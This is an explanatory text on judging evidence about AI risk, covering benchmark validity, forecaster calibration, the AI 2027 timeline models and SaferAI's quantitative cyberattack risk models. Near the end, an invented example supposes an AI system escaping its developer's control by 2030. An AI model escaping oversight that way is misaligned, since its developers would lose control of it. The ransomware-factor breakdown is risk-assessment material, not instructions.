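Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between measures of several traits, each measured by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more than measures of different traits by the same method. Otherwise the scores may depend more on the method than on the trait.

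The example below uses invented correlations for two traits, hacking and biology, and two methods, multiple-choice questions and practical tasks.

| | Hacking, multiple choice | Biology, multiple choice | Hacking, practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 0.75 | | |
| Hacking, practical | 0.45 | 0.30 | |
| Biology, practical | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These benchmarks fail the test because scores correlate more strongly between tests of the same format than between tests of the same skill. The two hacking measures correlate at only 0.45 and the two biology measures at 0.40, while the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.75 and the two practical ones at 0.70. A model that had only become better at multiple-choice questions would improve on both multiple-choice tests, and an assessor might mistake this for progress in hacking and biology.

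Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to real benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Benchmarks of reasoning correlated about as strongly with benchmarks of knowledge as with each other, so good results on both are weak evidence of two separate abilities. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effect of format was greatest for benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. When Desai and colleagues compared these with all other formats, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

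They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in developers' reports on new models, so a developer could present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias.

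Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly, but a label such as "bias" may cover several things, so poor agreement doesn't prove that any benchmark is bad.

### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) had already raised the same concern about safety benchmarks in general. It compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Scores on twenty such benchmarks might all rise because the model had become more capable, even if it was no safer.

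Later work found that the problem depends on the benchmark and even on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether they are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16.

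F1 also has a serious flaw on R-Judge, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Of the 571 records, 52.7 percent are unsafe, so the program would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7 percent of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so one can't replace another as a measure of safety, but the differences don't show that any of them is wrong. Small samples can also mislead. Across seven models, R-Judge's measure of harmless records and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. AgentHarm agreed with a separate test of whether attackers could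 trick models into answering harmful requests (a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports a conclusion about that behaviour, not about safety in general.

### Flaws that benchmarks share

Four common flaws can affect many benchmarks at once:

- leakage, when test questions or answers get into a model's training data
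- saturation
- faulty grading
- weak elicitation, when testers fail to draw out what a model can do

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each problem by its likelihood and awards points for reducing either. For example, unlimited access lets developers practise on a benchmark until they do well. This problem has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, which earns 0.56 points.

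The benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, meaning how well they stay reliable over time. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less out of 100, and only two, AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, scored above 28. Those two keep their test material secret, while most of the others publish theirs so that researchers can repeat the work. The scores are judgements about precautions, not measurements of how often a benchmark misleads anyone, and one author also helped create AILuminate, which scored highest. Still, if test material can leak from nearly all popular benchmarks, using twenty of them gives little protection against that problem.

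SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, had several of these flaws even though three experts reviewed each problem before its release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to risk assessment, because the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons explained in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

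The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. The faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up 16 percent of the whole set. A model that solved only the others would score about 84 percent, so the best score at the time, 80.9 percent, was much closer to saturation than it looked.

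Leakage of the problems into training data, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. The problems came from public software projects that many developers use for training. Other benchmarks built from public material carry the same risk, so training a model on a newer copy of the internet could raise its scores on many of them without improving its abilities much.

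Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Saturated benchmarks provide little evidence, even if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, a top score on a saturated benchmark had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Top scores on twenty such benchmarks would have a combined ratio of only about 3, less than the ratio of 4 from the single uplift study.

Weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the group upgraded its scaffold (the software through which a model works on a task) and changed the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores improved significantly when the group retested key models. If an assessor runs twenty benchmarks with the same poor scaffold, all twenty will tend to understate the model's ability. If the assessor then tests a new model with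 a better scaffold, all twenty scores may rise for that reason alone.

Since these flaws have different causes, an assessor can reduce r by choosing benchmarks that don't share them. In GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, so it is unlikely to share SWE-bench Verified's leaks or faulty test scripts. A rise on both would therefore be stronger evidence than a rise on two sets of public programming problems. A poor scaffold could still make both understate a model's ability, and evaluation awareness could affect both.

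## Forecasts of AI progress and the calibration of forecasters

Benchmarks measure existing models, but most risk assessments also depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so the assessor has to look at how the same forecasters did on earlier questions. When several forecasters agree, it also helps to know whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

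### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an assessor groups a forecaster's predictions by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. If a forecaster gave each of 50 events a 70 percent chance and 35 of them happened, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated at that level. If only 20 happened, the forecaster was overconfident.

Large crowds of forecasters are often well calibrated. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

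The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly than calibration does. For each question, the assessor takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 26 of the events happen.

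| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% for all 100 | 26 | Yes | 0.19 |
| B | 90% for 20, 10% for 80 | 18 of the 20, 8 of the 80 | Yes | 0.09 |
| C | 100% for the same 20, 0% for the other 80 | 18 of the 20, 8 of the 80 | No | 0.10 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one event from another. C is overconfident and still far more useful than A. The Brier score reflects both qualities, because it equals

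calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where b is the share of events that happened and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't. Here b(1 − b) is 0.19 for everyone. B and C both have a resolution of 0.10, A has none, and C alone has a calibration error, of 0.01. A forecaster who repeats the usual rate of hospital attacks every year may be well calibrated, but can't help a developer who wants to know whether a new model will change that rate.

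### Weighting experts by their record

An assessor might give more weight to the estimates of more accurate experts. Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of doing this, often called the classical model. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If an expert is calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

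The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by chance at least as much as the expert being scored did. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97, a second with counts of 3, 8, 7 and 2 scores 0.27, and a third with counts of 4, 6, 5 and 5 scores 0.0009. Cooke's method weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Even if the third expert scored twice as high as the first on that measure, the first would get more than 500 times as much weight. The method can also exclude experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

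Such steep weights can let one or two people decide the result, so the panel loses much of the benefit of averaging out individual errors. They also reduce the influence of experts who were merely unlucky. A perfectly calibrated expert has about a 4 percent chance of seeing five or more of 20 answers fall outside the range. In a panel of ten such experts, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is more than one in three.

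A more serious objection is that the test questions may not resemble the question that matters. An expert who knows last year's benchmark scores well may know little about hospital security. Weighting, like any pooling, also leaves shared errors in place, because the weighted estimate always falls between the experts' lowest and highest estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of forecasters on questions about catastrophic risk. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who took part between June and October 2022. According to the institute, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The participants answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade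 each other.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Neither group had thought that any of these four AI results was likely.

| AI outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
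| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad question were scored as a single yes-or-no forecast, the experts would get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

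Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. If they had agreed in 2022 that some AI capability was unlikely to arrive by 2025, their agreement would have been weak evidence, because the same thing had probably led both to underestimate AI and because they had spent months discussing the questions with each other.

However, the four results are not independent failures, because one surprise, faster progress in language models generally, could have caused them all. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, giving a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, and the ratio would then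 be less than 4.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, so pooling forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups would have. Even the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although it may have slightly beaten a rule that predicted no change.

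The results also show how much performance weights depend on the test questions. The experts would have earned more weight on the AI questions, and the superforecasters would have earned more on the green technology questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups again erred in the same direction, but this time they expected too much progress.

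More recent forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also predicted too little progress.

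Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent. Faulty test scripts limited honest scores on that benchmark to about 84 percent, which may explain part of the miss. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the benchmark forecast.

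### An expert panel that answers repeatedly

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts new questions roughly once a month for three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

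*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported, about a year after the experts answered. A 60 percent forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, and the score would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039. The score for a forecast with a distant deadline can therefore fail to reflect a large error about timing.

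Karger and colleagues also found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone doesn't show that disagreement. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of another question, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The question used a "metaprediction", in which people forecast what others will later judge to be true. Such answers are easy to misread as probabilities. Somebody who is certain that 30 percent of a panel will choose "rapid progress" and 70 percent "slow progress" would answer 30 percent for "rapid progress", even though they see no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

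### Two methods for dating a superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. Part of the case for it was a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated that date by two methods.

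The first method extended a trend in models' time horizons found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take humans. The best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that this length doubled every 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with central estimates of 1.5 months of human work from Jurkovic and 10 years from Lifland.

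They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability, and Jurkovic 40 percent, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The total approaches 45 months as n grows but never exceeds it. If a month is about 167 working hours and a year is 2,000, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. Reaching them would take 45 and 73 months at a constant pace, a difference of more than two years, but only 29 and 37 months on the accelerating curve. The assumption of acceleration therefore hid most of the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires.

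The second method started with an estimate of when models would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close the gaps between doing well on those tasks and doing an engineer's whole job. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives median gaps in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
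|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The model then shortened these periods on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Lifland's median date was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second, and Jurkovic's was 2027 by both. FutureSearch used only the second method and arrived at 2032. The two methods therefore agreed closely partly because of who had chosen the numbers.

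The list of gaps may also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they tend to find new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Lifland and Jurkovic's row for "anything else" allows for this, but nobody can measure the size of these unlisted gaps in advance.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon after a fixed period, even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. Lifland and Jurkovic applied the speed-up from AI-assisted research to all the curves, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

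According to titotal, the second method had the same problems because it contained much of the first. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. It then reran the time-horizon model from those later dates, with a shorter doubling time of about three months. The gaps added some new judgements, but the two methods still shared METR's trend, the probabilities of acceleration and the formula for AI-assisted research. Their similar dates therefore gave little support to any of these.

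METR's trend had only 11 data points, too few to show which curve it followed. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to them matched almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up rises from 1.1 times today to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives, the authors intended it to be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code produced 3.06. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* puts the effect on the first method at about nine months, and Lifland and Jurkovic report the same error in the second. The error made both methods' dates too early, so comparing them could not have exposed it.

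Lifland had revised both methods in May 2025, before the critique appeared. The revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second. Each median moved by more than a year, but the gap between them narrowed only from 16 months to 13.

The AI Futures Project still defended acceleration and argued that it should have given it a probability of more than 45 percent. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by METR's definition, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Long tasks also depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires them may improve at all long tasks at once. The AI in the nanosecond example would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so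 changing the starting horizon without changing the doubling time misapplies the forecasting model.

That answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show when acceleration begins or how strong it is. The authors describe their choice of curve as highly uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in places, but he welcomed the substance of the critique in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. After the authors made all the corrections, including some that titotal hadn't suggested, the first method's median was November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55 to 30 percent.

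### The revised model

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model for forecasting the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between then and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

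By August the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating how capable an automated coder must be: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The group acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen numbers that favoured their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

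The agreement supports the estimate of how capable an automated coder must be, because the three methods used different kinds of data. But each method supplied only that estimate, and all three forecasts used the same model for the rest, including the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on research.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had predicted progress that was too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human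 researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these start from data on Anthropic's recent progress. METR's report influenced the forecasters most, and METR said that an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. If the acceleration turns out to be closer to 1.3 times, several of the extrapolations could be too early for the same reason.

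Comparing predictions with events is a better test than comparing such methods with each other. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the original scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. This test can show that the scenario has been too fast so far, but not whether progress will accelerate at the point the scenario predicts.

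### From short questions to rare catastrophes

The tournament provided no evidence that a good record on short-term questions identifies the people to trust about catastrophes. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have made little systematic difference to the panel's estimate of the risk from AI.

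The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about which forecasters of AI risk are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If each group spread its risk evenly over 80 years, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 97.2 percent under the concerned group's forecast and almost 100 percent under the sceptics', so the likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptics would be only 1.03.

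Short-term questions also tend to concern things that have happened often before, such as elections or new benchmark scores, so forecasters can learn how often trends break. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

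The adversarial collaboration looked for such substitutes by searching for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates the most. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the question is whether an AI system escapes its developer's control by 2030. The concerned group gives this a 30 percent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if the system escapes and 11.4 percent if it doesn't. The sceptics give it a 5 percent chance, and put the risk at 1 percent if the system escapes and 0.07 percent if it doesn't. These figures reproduce the two groups' overall estimates.

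If an AI system does escape, the result favours the concerned group by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6 to 1. But the groups would then put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent and 1 percent, and the escape would have tested only their forecasts of the warning sign, not these figures.

Changes in forecasts offer another partial check. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, since they would already have made the change. If a panel's dates move earlier year after year, its members are probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the expert panel repeated a question from its first round in 2026. This made the pattern easier to test, but two rounds are too few to distinguish a bias from a response to real news.

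AI systems may soon produce large numbers of forecasts cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. We don't yet know how quickly their accuracy falls on less traditional questions, and asking several systems won't settle this if they learnt from the same data.

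## Turning benchmark scores into estimates of cyberattack damage

Neither a benchmark score nor a forecast of future scores tells a developer how much damage criminals could do with a new model. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, built nine risk models to estimate this for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report the results. The method has six steps:

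1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks as indicators of what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of benchmark performance.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

This is mostly chaining, so the incident records, benchmarks and expert judgement that go into it can't confirm one another.

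### A ransomware attack without AI

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. From the 560 combinations its lists allow, SaferAI chose nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change if attackers used AI. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The scenario that SaferAI documents most fully is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are a group of about ten people with resources of about $1 million. They steal the company's data, lock its systems and hope for a ransom of around $100,000. The expected damage per year is

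groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The probability of success is also a product, because an attack in this model succeeds only if every step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The table lists SaferAI's most likely values without AI and the points human experts raised about how AI would change those values.

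| Factor | Without AI | Points the experts raised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Whether newcomers lack technical skill or reputation and contacts |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Whether groups would risk the attention that more attacks bring |
| Getting in | 60% | Whether AI helps much before it can solve the harder benchmark tasks |
| Running malicious software | 50% | Whether AI helps only the weaker groups |
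| Gaining wider access rights | 70% | Whether the victim's defences matter more than the attacker's skill |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | Whether skill at puzzles carries over to real networks |
| Locking the systems | 80% | Whether anything but good backups and detection would still stop the attack |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% | Whether an AI that codes well also negotiates well |

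Multiplying the probabilities of success at the five technical steps, from getting in to locking the systems, gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 11 percent. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then succeed about 220 times a year, if we ignore the steps that nearly always work. The damage from each success includes the cost of recovery as well as any ransom. Because these factors multiply, expected damage would rise about fivefold if AI increased the number of groups, the attempts per group, the probability of success and the damage per success by half each.

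These inputs are rougher than they look in the table. To count the groups, the researchers assumed that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware from larger gangs and that 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent of the rest get in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. To get the ends of the range, they set several of these shares low together or high together. If errors in the shares are unrelated, the chance of such a combination is much smaller than the one in twenty that each end is supposed to mark. The range therefore allows generously for errors in the shares, but it doesn't account for any error in the figure of 700.

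Published statistics on attempts were even harder to use. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 500 a day for every person working in ransomware. The researchers suspected that such figures include every phishing email or automated scan. They estimated that a ten-person group could manage 150 attacks a year, while past attacks suggested 350, and they settled on 200.

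One outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review process, SaferAI replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a model with false ones and warned the reviewer that it might have done so. The reviewer objected to all three, but to two of them only mildly. SaferAI had raised the probability of one step from 50 to 85 percent, and the reviewer called the range "probably a little high" and suggested 60. The reviewer caught the error, but the false figure may still have pulled their own estimate upwards. Murray and colleagues list this risk, known as anchoring, among their models' limitations.

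### From benchmark tasks to risk factors

SaferAI considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected most of the others because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used a language model as the judge. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Each factor in a risk model depends on only one of the two benchmarks.

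No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware groups, so experts have to estimate the link. For each risk factor, they estimate its value if attackers had full access to an AI model and a given task was the hardest the model could reliably solve. An expert might say that an attacker's chance of getting in stays near 60 percent with an AI that solves only easy tasks, reaches 75 percent with one that solves tasks of medium difficulty, and reaches 95 percent with one that solves them all. An assessor can then estimate the risk from a new model by running the benchmark and looking up the experts' values for its result. SaferAI tried the idea in a smaller pilot earlier in 2025, in which experts used Cybench to estimate a single risk factor.

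The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They first study the material and answer alone, giving four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes and letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop, where experienced forecasters press them on points of disagreement. Afterwards they answer again alone, without having to change their answers or agree with the group, and the organisers combine these second answers.

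Gathering the expert estimates takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of estimates and reasons per round, for one of the nine scenarios.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups, than for probabilities, and the spread for quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures whether experts allowed for disagreement, but it can't show whether they were well calibrated, because the whole group could be wrong. Some individual answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third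 of its value without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability.

The mapping is also hard to apply to a real AI model, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In BountyBench's hardest setting, the best available result was five solved tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. It then treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. The model had actually solved only two of those fourteen tasks, plus three harder ones. The experts had therefore described the risk from a hypothetical model with considerably different abilities from the real one.

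### Combining the estimates and the results

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, and an assessor can read an average or a range from it.

Simply multiplying the most likely values would give too low a figure when the ranges are lopsided. SaferAI fits a curve to each quantity whose average is

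(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If we treat 1 and 40 as the limits for the number of groups, the average is 13.5, compared with a most likely value of 10. With limits of 75 and 500, the average number of attempts per group is 229, compared with a most likely value of 200. The expected total is then about 3,100 attempts a year, instead of the 2,000 we get from the most likely values.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. This matters because someone who expects AI to bring in more groups may also expect it to make attacks more successful. Suppose eight of nine experts think AI changes nothing, while the ninth thinks it triples the number of groups, the attempts, the probability of success and the damage. The ninth expert's total is 3⁴, or 81 times the baseline, and the average over all nine is 9.9 times the baseline.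 If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only 2.2 times the baseline. Keeping each expert's estimates together preserves the disagreement between experts, but it also lets one person determine most of the average.

Similarly, in the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, a minority of very high simulated results pulled the average increase in damage above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

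The models estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks would raise the expected damage significantly further. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The ransomware models did not clearly show that AI would shift attackers to larger companies, and the results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

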